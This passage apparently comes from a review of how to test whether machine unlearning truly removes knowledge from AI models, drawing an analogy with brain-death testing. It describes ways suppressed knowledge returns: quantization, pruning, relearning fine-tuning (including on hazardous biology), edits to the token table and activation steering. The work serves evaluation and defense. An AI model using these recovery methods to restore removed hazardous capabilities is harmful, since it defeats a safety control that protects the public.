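Unlearning often trains on one phrasing of each fact, so the model may lose the answer only for questions phrased similarly. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) give the example of Stephen King's birth year in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*. Training can stop a model from writing "1947" without stopping it from choosing option A when 1947 is listed there, because the training never lowered the probability of the letter "A". In their tests, refusal training cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on direct questions but by only 5% on multiple-choice ones.

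Any single test format can miss knowledge the model still has. A developer should judge the model by the format in which it does best, and compare it in that format with a reference model that was never taught the material. Khan and colleagues did this by rearranging the options in science questions. Of the forgotten questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they got 25% right in all the other orders tested, compared with 6% for the reference. On a second benchmark the figures were 9% and 7%, which would come close to ruling out this confounder.

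The medical list has no equivalent of this problem. A pupil that can't react to one flashlight won't react to another, so doctors don't need to try ten versions of the same stimulus.

### Numerical precision and pruning

Quantizing or pruning a model can bring back a capability it seemed to have lost. Developers often compress models in these ways before release to save memory and computation. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values, so that it can be stored with fewer bits. Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero.

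Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, can bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. They used gradient ascent and NPO to make models forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. When the training included a term to protect other knowledge, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised that figure to 83%. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

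The explanation is simple arithmetic. Quantization to $N$ bits replaces a weight $w$ with

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $\max|w|$ is the size of the largest weight in the group and $\Delta$ is the distance between allowed values. If the largest weight is 200, $\Delta$ is 25 for 4 bits and about 1.6 for 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both numbers become 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they become about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change survives.

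Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to a model's weights because large ones would damage its other abilities. Rounding the weights to a lower precision can easily erase such small changes. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that even a large update changes each weight of an 8-billion-parameter model by only about a millionth, while the gaps between values in a common 4-bit format are more than 800 times as large.

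The effect is clearer when the unlearned model is compared with a reference model retrained without the material to be forgotten. On the news articles, the model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term scored 28.9 for forgotten knowledge at full precision, below the reference's 33.1, so it appeared to have forgotten too much. After 4-bit rounding, it scored 50.1, compared with 36.0 for the reference and 54.4 for the original model. Its score was then about three quarters of the way from the reference's to the original's.

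Later work confirms the effect, but its size varies a lot. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearned models kept about 13% of the original's knowledge of the news articles at full precision and 54% after 4-bit rounding. They reduced the problem by simulating the rounding during unlearning. The gradient-ascent model then scored 28.3 after compression instead of 50.1, but its score for retained knowledge was 32.8 instead of 47.7. *Forgetting That Sticks* found a much smaller return, of 0.06 to 0.07 on its scale. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method whose forgetting mostly survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits.

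Another small 2026 experiment extended the 2024 result to pruning and to TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. It used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three unlearning methods, including SimNPO, a variant of NPO. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer on the forget set. This probability was 0.992 before unlearning and 0.104 in a reference model that was never taught the forget set.

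| Method | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit | 20% of weights pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

All three methods looked successful before compression but failed almost completely after heavy pruning. SimNPO was the last to fail, probably because it had changed the weights two to four times as much as the others. The largest changes tended to be in weights close to zero, which pruning removes first.

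When a fifth of the weights were pruned from the model unlearned with gradient difference, its general score rose from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the reference's 0.648, but nearly all the forgotten answers came back. A developer who tested only general ability after compression would have seen the improvement and missed the recovered answers. This was a single project on one model and one set of invented facts, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the pattern agrees with the earlier findings.

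To rule out this confounder, a developer needs to compress the reference as well and check that the compressed model can still answer retained questions. If the developer publishes the weights, the tests should include the common forms of compression, because other people will use compressed versions that tests of the uncompressed model don't cover. No medical confounder works like this, and rewarming a patient is a poor comparison because full precision is not an abnormal state that the evaluator has to correct.

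### No waiting period and no agreed list

Doctors can wait for a sedative to clear or for stunned brain cells to recover, but waiting does nothing to a model's weights, so the developer has to check for each confounder.

Doctors also largely agree on what to exclude. The US, UK and Irish rules set different limits, but all cover low body temperature, low blood pressure, abnormal blood chemistry, sedatives and paralysis. Model evaluators have not agreed on the items, let alone the limits. Khan and colleagues require evidence that the model learned the forget set, a working scorer and correct training code before they interpret any result. They treat a model as healthy if its accuracy on the retain set is at least 70%. Kaleem requires a model to keep at least 80% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, and allows its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, to rise by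 no more than 20%. On both of Kaleem's models, gradient difference never forgot enough while staying within these limits.

Khan and colleagues would still consider a model healthy after its accuracy on the retain set fell from 95% to 72%, but Kaleem would require 76%. The sodium limits for brain-death testing also differ between London and New York. Doctors in both cities measure sodium, however, whereas the usual test of an unlearned model still covers only the full-precision version, according to *Forgetting That Sticks*.

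## Provoking a response: the apnea test and the relearning test

Even after examiners rule out confounders, a patient on a ventilator may fail to breathe only because nothing is prompting the brain to do so. Carbon dioxide is the main signal to breathe, and the ventilator keeps clearing it from the blood, so the apnea test lets it build up. The closest equivalent for a model is the relearning test, in which evaluators check whether limited fine-tuning brings the forgotten material back.

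### Raising the carbon dioxide level

Doctors begin by checking that the patient can safely go without the ventilator's breaths for several minutes. Under the US recommendations that Guideline Central reproduces, the patient must not have low oxygen, blood volume or blood pressure. The carbon dioxide pressure (35–45 mm Hg) and pH (7.35–7.45) of the arterial blood should be normal. Doctors then give the patient pure oxygen for at least ten minutes and take a blood sample to record the starting values.

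Next, they stop the ventilator's breaths but keep supplying oxygen, for example through a thin tube in the windpipe. The blood still takes up oxygen this way, while carbon dioxide accumulates. Doctors watch for breaths and take another blood sample after 8–10 minutes. The result is consistent with brain death if the patient has not breathed, the pH is below 7.30, and the carbon dioxide level is high enough. If that level started at $C_0$, the final level $C$ must satisfy

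$$C\ge\max(60,\;C_0+20)\ \text{mm Hg}.$$

The target is 60 for a baseline of 35 and 65 for a baseline of 45. If a patient goes from 45 to 62 without breathing, the result is undetermined because the target wasn't reached. If the patient is stable, doctors can continue past ten minutes, taking a new sample at least every two minutes, or start again and wait longer.

Doctors must stop the apnea test early if oxygen saturation keeps falling below 85%, if blood pressure drops too low despite treatment, or if the heart develops a dangerous rhythm. If they expect to have to stop, they should take a blood sample before reconnecting the ventilator, since the patient may already have reached the target. If the patient hasn't, they repeat the test when it is safe or use an ancillary test.

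A single breath at any carbon dioxide level ends the evaluation, because it shows that the patient's breathing center works. If the patient doesn't breathe at 48 mm Hg, the level may still be too low to trigger a breath. The target carbon dioxide level therefore matters only when the patient doesn't breathe.

Some people with severe lung disease have chronically high carbon dioxide, which makes their brains less sensitive to it. For someone whose usual level is 55, a level of 60 barely stimulates breathing. If doctors know the usual level, they start the test there and require a rise of 20, so this patient has to reach 75. If they suspect the problem but don't know the usual level, they estimate it and must add an ancillary test even if the patient never breathes. The extra test makes sense because the estimate could be badly wrong. If doctors started the test at 45 for a patient whose usual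 level is 60, the patient would meet the target at 65, only 5 above usual.

The same principle applies to models. A lack of response counts as evidence only if the stimulus was strong enough to make an intact system respond, and the strength required can differ between systems.

### The relearning test and its controls

The cleanest version of the relearning test uses facts that don't predict one another. Evaluators split the forget set at random, fine-tune the unlearned model on one part, and score it on the other. Training on the first part can't teach the answers in the second, but it may undo whatever unlearning did to suppress both.

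Two other models should go through the same training. A model that was never taught the facts shows how much of the final score comes from the training itself, for instance from practice with the question format. The second model, known to hold the facts in suppressed form, shows whether the training was strong enough to bring them back. The developer can make it by unlearning a copy of the original model with the early layers frozen. The original model can't serve this purpose because it already answers correctly without the training.

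In the Tamsin Orrell example, each half of the forget set has 24 people, and guessing gives an average of 2 right answers. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented scores out of 24 after training.

| Unlearned model | Never-taught reference | Known suppressed model | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20 | Pass |
| 17 | 2 | 20 | Fail |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Undetermined: the training was too weak |
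| 15 | 14 | 21 | Undetermined: the training gave the answers away |

Without the suppressed model, the third row would look like a pass. It corresponds to the patient who reached only 62. The fourth row would look like a fail if there were no reference model, which had never learned the birthplaces but did almost as well. That could happen if, for example, the names in the first half revealed a pattern that also fitted the second.

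As in the apnea test, a positive response counts even when the stimulus was weak. If the unlearned model had scored 17 in the third row, it would have failed, whatever the suppressed model scored. The score has to be clearly above chance, though. A model that only guesses gets five or more right about 4% of the time, so a real test should use more than 24 questions.

The closest equivalent to the blood sample is the model's score on the 24 people it was trained on. If it still can't give their birthplaces, the fine-tuning failed, and its answers about the others mean little. Even a perfect score isn't enough, because the model may learn those 24 birthplaces without any change to the mechanism that suppresses the rest.

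### Recovery from part of the forget set

The split design comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They started from a strict definition of removal. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ stands for the weights after unlearning, removal requires

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. After complete removal, the weights would contain no clue to the right year.

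Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with relearning tests on Llama 3 8B. They used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to make the model unlearn dates of historical events, several academic subjects, and a version of the WMDP questions with most of the overlap removed. They then trained the model on 628 questions and scored it on another 157. They used ordinary prose for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the test.

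When unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%, the relearned models scored at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same training. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original scored 80%, a model with none of the knowledge left would still score 25% by guessing, a ratio of 31%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, more than four fifths of the way from guessing to the original's score.

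Their experiments with invented birthdays include both controls. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after training on some of them, against 25% for guessing. They also taught a model the birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the upper half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and the relearning test quickly brought it back to 83%. The training could therefore restore facts hidden in this way, but taught very little to a model that had never learned them.

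Two methods came close to passing on the same dataset. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the ratio for the birthdays stayed below 35%, though RMU still did badly. Deeb and Roger warn that this is weak evidence about knowledge from a model's main training, which is harder to unlearn. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* suggests that recently added facts are easier to unlearn because this may only require reversing the fine-tuning that added them.

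An unlearning method could pass the relearning test without removing the facts if it hid each one in a different part of the model, because training on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which carry over from one problem to another.

### Recovery from text without the answers

An evaluator can also fine-tune on text that is only loosely related to the forgotten material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) called this benign relearning. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of TOFU's fictional authors. They chose one book by each author as a target, then trained the unlearned model on questions that never mentioned the target books. One author had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. When asked to complete a list of the author's books, the unlearned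 model gave a made-up title, "Tensor Law". After training on text that mentioned only the first book, it correctly gave the second.

An experiment with *Harry Potter* gave a similar result. A model that had unlearned the series gave "Emily" as the name of the character who campaigns for house-elves. It answered "Hermione Granger" again after training on passages that left out her name. In both experiments, the missing name returned more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been light, and less often as the unlearning went deeper.

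A further experiment suggests how this works. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was sometimes followed by "Mark". After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on text that stopped at "Anthony", and "Mark" became more likely too. Unlearning had made each name improbable but left the link between them, so restoring the first helped restore the second.

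The pair returned more often with more relearning and when the original link was stronger. When it had occurred seven times in the original lists, it returned in 8% of outputs after 7 steps of relearning, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17, but when it had occurred only once, it didn't return at all. An evaluator who stopped at 7 steps could have missed most of a very strong association, and the pair that had occurred once might have needed a stronger stimulus to return.

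A relearning test can use very little data. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested models trained to unlearn hazardous biology. Fine-tuning the RMU model on ten examples from the retain set raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original model's 64.4%. The NPO model went from 29.5% to 52.7%. The examples came from material the developers meant the models to keep, so they could hardly have taught enough biology to explain the rise. Łucki and colleagues treat the small amount of training needed as evidence that the knowledge remained, since enough further training can teach any model the material.

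### Wording and topic

Text on the same topic has less of an advantage in bringing back forgotten knowledge than the BLUR benchmark suggested, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026). BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each dataset, but the datasets differed in size, so some models received more training than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On the *Harry Potter* questions, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

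They then compared topic with sentence form. The targets were questions asking for the full name of a fictional author, given the author's birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained different questions about the same authors. The other asked for full names in the same form as the targets, but about authors the model was supposed to remember. Yoon and colleagues measured the similarity of two strings $s_1$ and $s_2$ as

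$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other and the bars stand for length. The average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the set with the same form and 0.23 for the set with the same authors.

The questions with the same form but about other authors consistently brought back more of the names than the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, they restored the forgotten names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though they mentioned those authors by name.

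Unlearning seems to have mostly suppressed the standard opening of the answers, "The full name of the author is", and suppressed the names themselves less. Questions about other authors made that opening probable again, and the forgotten names came back after it. When Yoon and colleagues rephrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 unlearning steps.

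This looks like better unlearning, but rephrasing also cut the similarity between the relearning data and the forget set to 0.22, so the same relearning data may have been a weaker stimulus for the new model. To rule that out, an evaluator would also need to try relearning data that match the rephrased questions.

### Associations in the token table

Suppressed knowledge may also return because unlearning has missed a part of the model that stores it. A language model first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Most unlearning methods don't change this table, so the embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "wand" may still mark the two words as related.

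Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested whether editing the table makes relearning harder. Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share and selects those connected with the unwanted concept. It then changes the embedding $e_t$ of each relevant token $t$ to

$$e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{i,t}\,z_i.$$

Here $F$ is the set of selected directions, $z_i$ is one of them, $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of $z_i$ the token's embedding contains, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the edit. The method changed at most 0.14% of the vocabulary's tokens for any one concept.

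Suslik and colleagues removed 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and World War II, from two models, then fine-tuned the models on a few paragraphs about each concept. Llama-3.1-8B scored 84% before any unlearning, and guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy after relearning was 70% with RMU alone and 47% with RMU and EMBER together. Adding EMBER to CRISP, another earlier method, lowered accuracy after relearning from 76% to 52%. The best combination, which edited both the embeddings and later layers by subtracting directions, reached only 35% after relearning, 6 points more than before it.

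The improvement is large, and some of the remaining 6 points could be new learning, since the paragraphs were about the concept itself. However, the best combination also reduced accuracy on similar subjects from 92% to 76%. Suslik and colleagues mention another weakness, which fine-tuning on paragraphs doesn't test for. In models that use the same table for reading and producing tokens, such as Gemma, EMBER edits only the copy used for reading, so someone could restore it from the intact copy.

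### Forgotten images

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain from scratch, so researchers can compare an unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten data. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained a classifier on small photographs of ten kinds of object and made it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier can usually recognize an ordinary picture of an airplane even if it was never trained on that picture.

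After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was around 50%, roughly what the retrained model achieved. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the retained pictures alone. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed near 50%. The fine-tuning contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the difference must come from something unlearning left behind. Fine-tuning on pictures the model had never trained on restored slightly less accuracy than fine-tuning on the retained ones.

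Further training on retained data is often routine maintenance and would not usually make a developer suspicious, so a model could regain what it had forgotten without anyone trying to restore it.

The forgotten pictures belonged to a class that the model could still recognize. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) studied models that had been made to forget a whole class, and tried to restore it without using real pictures. They generated artificial activations, selected those that the model could not classify confidently, labeled them as the missing class, and retrained only the final layer. This substantially restored several forgotten classes, with little loss elsewhere.

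The reference changes how much of this counts against unlearning. Dehghani and colleagues gave each model a relearning score, $RS$, which is high if the forgotten class returns and the others survive. They then calculated

$$\Delta RS=RS_{\text{unlearned}}-RS_{\text{retrained}}.$$

The difference was positive for only some of the methods. For the others, the retrained model, which had never seen the class, could learn it just as well, presumably because features learned from other objects were enough to identify it. Without the retrained model for comparison, all of these recoveries would have looked like failed unlearning.

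### How the settings change the verdict

Even with a good reference, the result can depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the fine-tuning. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model that had unlearned 20 of TOFU's fictional authors. They varied the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights), the length of training, the data and the algorithm that makes the updates.

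They measured extraction strength, which shows how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can finish it correctly. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model needs the first 15, the extraction strength is $1-15/20=0.25$. The table shows part of their results. All fine-tuning used the forgotten and retained answers together, and the learning rates are multiples of Chen and colleagues' standard rate.

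| Fine-tuning | Never-taught reference | RMU | NPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| One pass, half the standard rate | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| One pass, standard rate | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| One pass, ten times the standard rate | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Three passes, standard rate | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 |
| Ten passes, standard rate | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

An evaluator who used half the standard rate would have found that RMU stayed below the never-taught reference and apparently passed. Doubling the rate makes it fail clearly. At ten times the standard rate, the difference nearly disappears again, but only because the fine-tuning has damaged every model, including the reference. Their general scores fell from between 0.57 and 0.59 to about 0.45.

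The last row shows the opposite problem. After ten passes, even the reference has begun to learn the answers, because this version of the test trains the models on the forgotten material itself. It leaves no untrained half to score, so the evidence is how much faster the unlearned model learns the answers than the reference does, measured by the relearning ratio.

The update algorithm also mattered. At ten times the standard rate, the RMU model recovered nothing with stochastic gradient descent, a simple algorithm, but reached 0.597 with Adagrad. With the standard settings, it reached 0.038 after training on the forgotten answers alone and 0.461 after training on the retained answers as well. This comparison has the flaw that Yoon and colleagues found in BLUR. One pass through the forgotten answers alone is much shorter, so the two runs differed in the amount of training as well as its content.

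Chen and colleagues disregard any setting in which no unlearned model's score rises by at least 0.10, because such a setting gives no information about robustness. This rule resembles the carbon dioxide target. But if every method under test had removed the knowledge, the rule would discard a sound test. Including a deliberately suppressed model avoids this problem, because the evaluator knows that its score should rise.

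Other studies also support trying many settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that some unlearning methods slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range. Deeb and Roger had to search more widely than usual to break a method designed to resist fine-tuning, but they then recovered as much by fine-tuning the unlearned model as by fine-tuning the original.

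Relearning results also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes chance events in training, such as the order of the examples. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) summarized the recovery of forgotten material over 64 training steps as a single number, from 0 for no recovery to 1 for immediate full recovery. Adding its method lowered that number by an average of 0.101 across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.032. The number fell with every seed, but the size of the drop varied considerably. Chen and colleagues used one seed throughout, so small differences in their table may be due to chance, but the jump from 0.047 to 0.461 probably isn't.

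### Small recoveries that mean little

A small rise in accuracy after fine-tuning is reassuring only if the model had already lost the capability and otherwise worked normally. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a larger model, which lowered its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions only slightly, from 58% to 56%. Fine-tuning on retained data then lowered it to 54%. This drop isn't evidence that the model resisted relearning, because the noise had removed almost none of the capability and so left almost nothing to recover.

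Comparing how much scores rise after relearning is also misleading when models start from different scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saved copies of the models throughout unlearning and compared methods using copies that had forgotten to roughly the same degree.

A badly damaged model may regain little accuracy after fine-tuning because it can no longer answer anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that three damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained at most 1.2 percentage points, while an RMU version of Zephyr-7B that still worked regained 28. In another model, fine-tuning partly repaired the general damage, so accuracy rose without any sign that the forgotten knowledge specifically had come back. Evaluators can separate these cases by also testing the model after fine-tuning on questions it was meant to retain, just as they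 check for general damage beforehand.

### How much training is enough

Doctors can use nearly the same carbon dioxide target for every adult because human brainstems are fairly alike, and the guideline adjusts it for patients known to differ. Models vary much more in size, training and how someone has suppressed the capability, so the relearning test has no equivalent of the 60 mm Hg target. Researchers also haven't agreed on a standard procedure. *BLADE* (2026) reports one pass over the forget set with a single learning rate and a single seed, while Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and took the best result from six passes.

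An evaluator could instead find the right amount of relearning training for each model by increasing it until a model with the capability deliberately suppressed shows it again, and checking that a model never taught the capability still does not. The range of amounts that meet both conditions should be wide for independent facts, but may be narrow for a skill such as multiplication.

It also makes sense to try several kinds of data and several learning rates, as an attacker would. The apnea test is hard on a patient, but evaluators can repeat a relearning test on as many copies of the model as their compute allows. They then have to search just as widely with the reference model that was never taught the capability, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be higher than a typical one.

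The relearning test is inconclusive if no setting restores the capability in the suppressed model without also teaching it to the reference model, no matter how little the unlearned model recovers. A doctor with an inconclusive apnea test would turn to an ancillary test, and a developer would likewise need evidence other than the model's answers.

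## Tests that look inside: blood flow and model activations

Doctors can't always complete the bedside tests. Facial injuries may keep them from examining the eyes, and damage high in the spinal cord can prevent breathing even if the brainstem is sending the signal. In these cases, doctors add an ancillary test, which measures something inside the head and needs no response from the patient. Researchers can do something similar with a model by examining its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) instead of its answers.

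### Blood flow to the brain

All the ancillary tests that the 2023 US guideline accepts look for blood flow, because the injuries that cause brain death usually stop it. Damaged tissue swells inside a skull that can't expand, so the pressure there rises. Suthar, Jhaveri and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death*, describe the result with a simple relationship:

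$$\text{flow}=\frac{P_a-P_s}{R}.$$

Here $P_a$ is the mean pressure in the arteries, $P_s$ is the pressure inside the skull, and $R$ is the resistance of the brain's blood vessels. If $P_a$ is 90 mm Hg and $P_s$ rises from 10 to 40, $P_a - P_s$ falls from 80 to 50. The vessels can still keep the flow steady by widening, but 50 is about the lowest difference at which they can do so. Once the pressure in the skull exceeds the arterial pressure between heartbeats, the blood that each beat pushes forward runs back. The brain gets no net supply of blood, and its nerve cells die within 10 to 15 minutes.

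The guideline accepts three tests. In catheter angiography, doctors inject dye into the four arteries that supply the brain and take X-rays. After brain death, the dye stops near the point where the arteries enter the skull. In scintigraphy, they inject a radioactive tracer, preferably one that passes from the blood into brain tissue. If no tracer reaches the brain, the skull looks hollow on the scan. Transcranial Doppler, which the guideline accepts only for adults, uses ultrasound to measure flow in the arteries at the base of the brain. Suthar and colleagues cite an estimate that it detects 89% of brain-dead patients and wrongly indicates brain death in 1% of others.

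Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, is no longer on the list. Spears and colleagues note that the original Harvard criteria recommended it for every patient. The US recommendations that Guideline Central reproduces don't explain the change, but the review *Ancillary tests for brain death* describes two serious weaknesses. EEG measures only the cortex, the brain's outer layer, so a flat recording reveals little about the brainstem. The recording can also be affected by electrical noise in the room, sedation, cold and metabolic disorders. EEG would therefore help doctors least in some of the cases where the bedside examination is also unreliable.

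The main advantage of testing blood flow is that a sedative can silence nerve cells without stopping the blood that reaches them. But flow tests can be wrong in both directions. Suthar and colleagues warn that angiography can wrongly suggest brain death if the patient's blood pressure is very low. Conversely, a drain or an opening in the skull can relieve the pressure inside it, so that blood keeps flowing through a brain that no longer works. The same paper quotes 100% accuracy for scintigraphy, which is hard to believe because it then describes how blood flow in an injured scalp can look like flow in the brain. Zack Dunlap, an American, recovered after he was declared brain-dead, although a scan had apparently shown no blood flow in his brain.

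### Using a scan when the patient is sedated

The US guideline forbids doctors from using an ancillary test to diagnose brain death in a patient who is cold or has high levels of sedatives. The UK code from the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges requires an ancillary test if doctors can't exclude the effects of sedatives. The rules conflict for a patient with a high measured level, but they don't cover exactly the same patients, since a UK doctor may only suspect that a little of the drug remains.

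The US recommendations give no reason for the ban, but another of their rules suggests one. They require an ancillary test when doctors can't correct a patient's blood chemistry, but doctors can usually warm a cold patient or wait for a sedative to clear. A diagnosis made before then would rest almost entirely on the scan, because the missing reflexes would be weak evidence.

Suppose doctors used Doppler on 1,000 heavily sedated patients, 200 of whom were brain-dead. With the error rates above, the test would indicate brain death in 178 of those 200 and in 8 of the 800 who were alive. So 8 of the 186 positive results, or about 4%, would be from living patients, which is far too many when waiting a few days could have prevented the mistake.

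The argument for the UK rule is that doctors may not know when they have waited long enough. Cold, organ failure and long infusions can make a sedative last longer, and the evidence from a blood-flow test doesn't depend on calculating the delay correctly. The Academy says doctors should order the test only if they already strongly suspect death, and must still examine the patient as fully as possible. It adds that no ancillary test fully replaces the clinical diagnosis. In 2022, Spears and colleagues also recommended ancillary testing when doctors couldn't exclude a confounder.

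The US rule seems better when doctors can measure the drug and expect it to clear. The UK rule is easier to defend when they can do neither, because they then wouldn't know how long to wait. That rule would be much harder to defend if UK doctors still relied on EEG, which the sedative could also flatten.

### When two tests make the same mistakes

A second test helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose two tests each miss 10% of models in which a capability is suppressed. Out of 1,000 such models, the first test passes 100. If the second test's errors are independent, it passes 10 of those 100, or 1% of the original 1,000. If it misses the same models as the first, it passes all 100.

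Most pairs of tests will fall somewhere in between. If each test misses a share $m$ of suppressed models and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

With $m=0.1$, this is $0.01+0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the figure for independent tests.

If sedation is the worry, this is a good reason to follow a bedside examination with a flow test instead of an EEG. It also shows why a flow test can't correct for low blood pressure, which can both abolish reflexes and keep the dye out of the brain. Doctors have to correct the pressure before either test.

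### Linear probes and the logit lens

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's activations. In the example of Tamsin Orrell, the invented person from Lisbon, the developer could show the model each name in the retain set and record the activations $h$ at one layer. The probe calculates

$$q=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the numbers in $W$ and $b$ until $q$ favors the right one of the twelve birth cities. The developer then applies the probe to Orrell and the other 47 people in the forget set. If it names their cities much more often than one time in twelve, information about the cities must still be in the activations. The developer has to leave these 48 people out of the probe's training, because otherwise it could simply memorize which name goes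 with which city.

The logit lens needs no training. A language model's last step turns the final activations into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$q_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_{\text{out}}\,\operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\right).$$

$W_{\text{out}}$ contains the model's own output weights, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally does before using them. In an invented example with a twelve-layer model, the lens might give Lisbon a probability of 60% at layer 8, while the last layer gives Cairo 70%. This result would suggest that the suppression happens in the last four layers.

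Internal tests can find information that the model can't use, which may waste a developer's time and money. For example, if people with Portuguese surnames were more likely to come from Lisbon, a probe might predict Orrell's city from the name alone, even in a model that had never learned it. Running the same procedure on a reference model that was never taught the city would reveal this. Internal tests can also miss information stored in a form they can't read, which can lead to false certification. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and the logit lens can miss "Lisbon" if an early layer encodes it differently from the last one.

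### Restoring features in image models

Researchers can check whether a model can use a piece of information by changing its activations and seeing whether the answer returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues did this in *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) for 12 methods of making image classifiers forget a class. They took a model pretrained on a large general image collection and fine-tuned it to sort pictures into ten classes. They then used each method to make the model forget one class, birds in one dataset and gas pumps in another.

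They first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the features that best identified the forgotten class. Turning these off lowered accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point, so the features were specific to the forgotten class.

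Jang and colleagues then showed each picture to the original model and the unlearned one, and changed every selected feature in the unlearned model to

$$\hat h_j=h_j^{\text{unl}}+\alpha\left(h_j^{\text{orig}}-h_j^{\text{unl}}\right),\qquad \alpha=10.$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ would copy the original value, but $\alpha=10$ goes far beyond it. For example, a feature that was 5 in the original model and 2 in the unlearned one becomes 32. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class before the change and the best result from changing any one of three layers.

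| Method | Birds before | Birds after | Gas pumps before | Gas pumps after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retraining from the pretrained model | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SSD, which weakens selected weights | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| EU-K, which resets some layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy rose above 80% in both datasets. One of the eight was retraining, even though it usually serves as the standard for true absence. This happened because Jang and colleagues left the forgotten class out of the fine-tuning but started from the same pretrained model, which had already learned features that distinguish birds and gas pumps. The retrained model therefore could not stand in for a model that had never learned to recognize a bird. It may still be an adequate reference for a developer who only has to delete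 one set of bird photographs.

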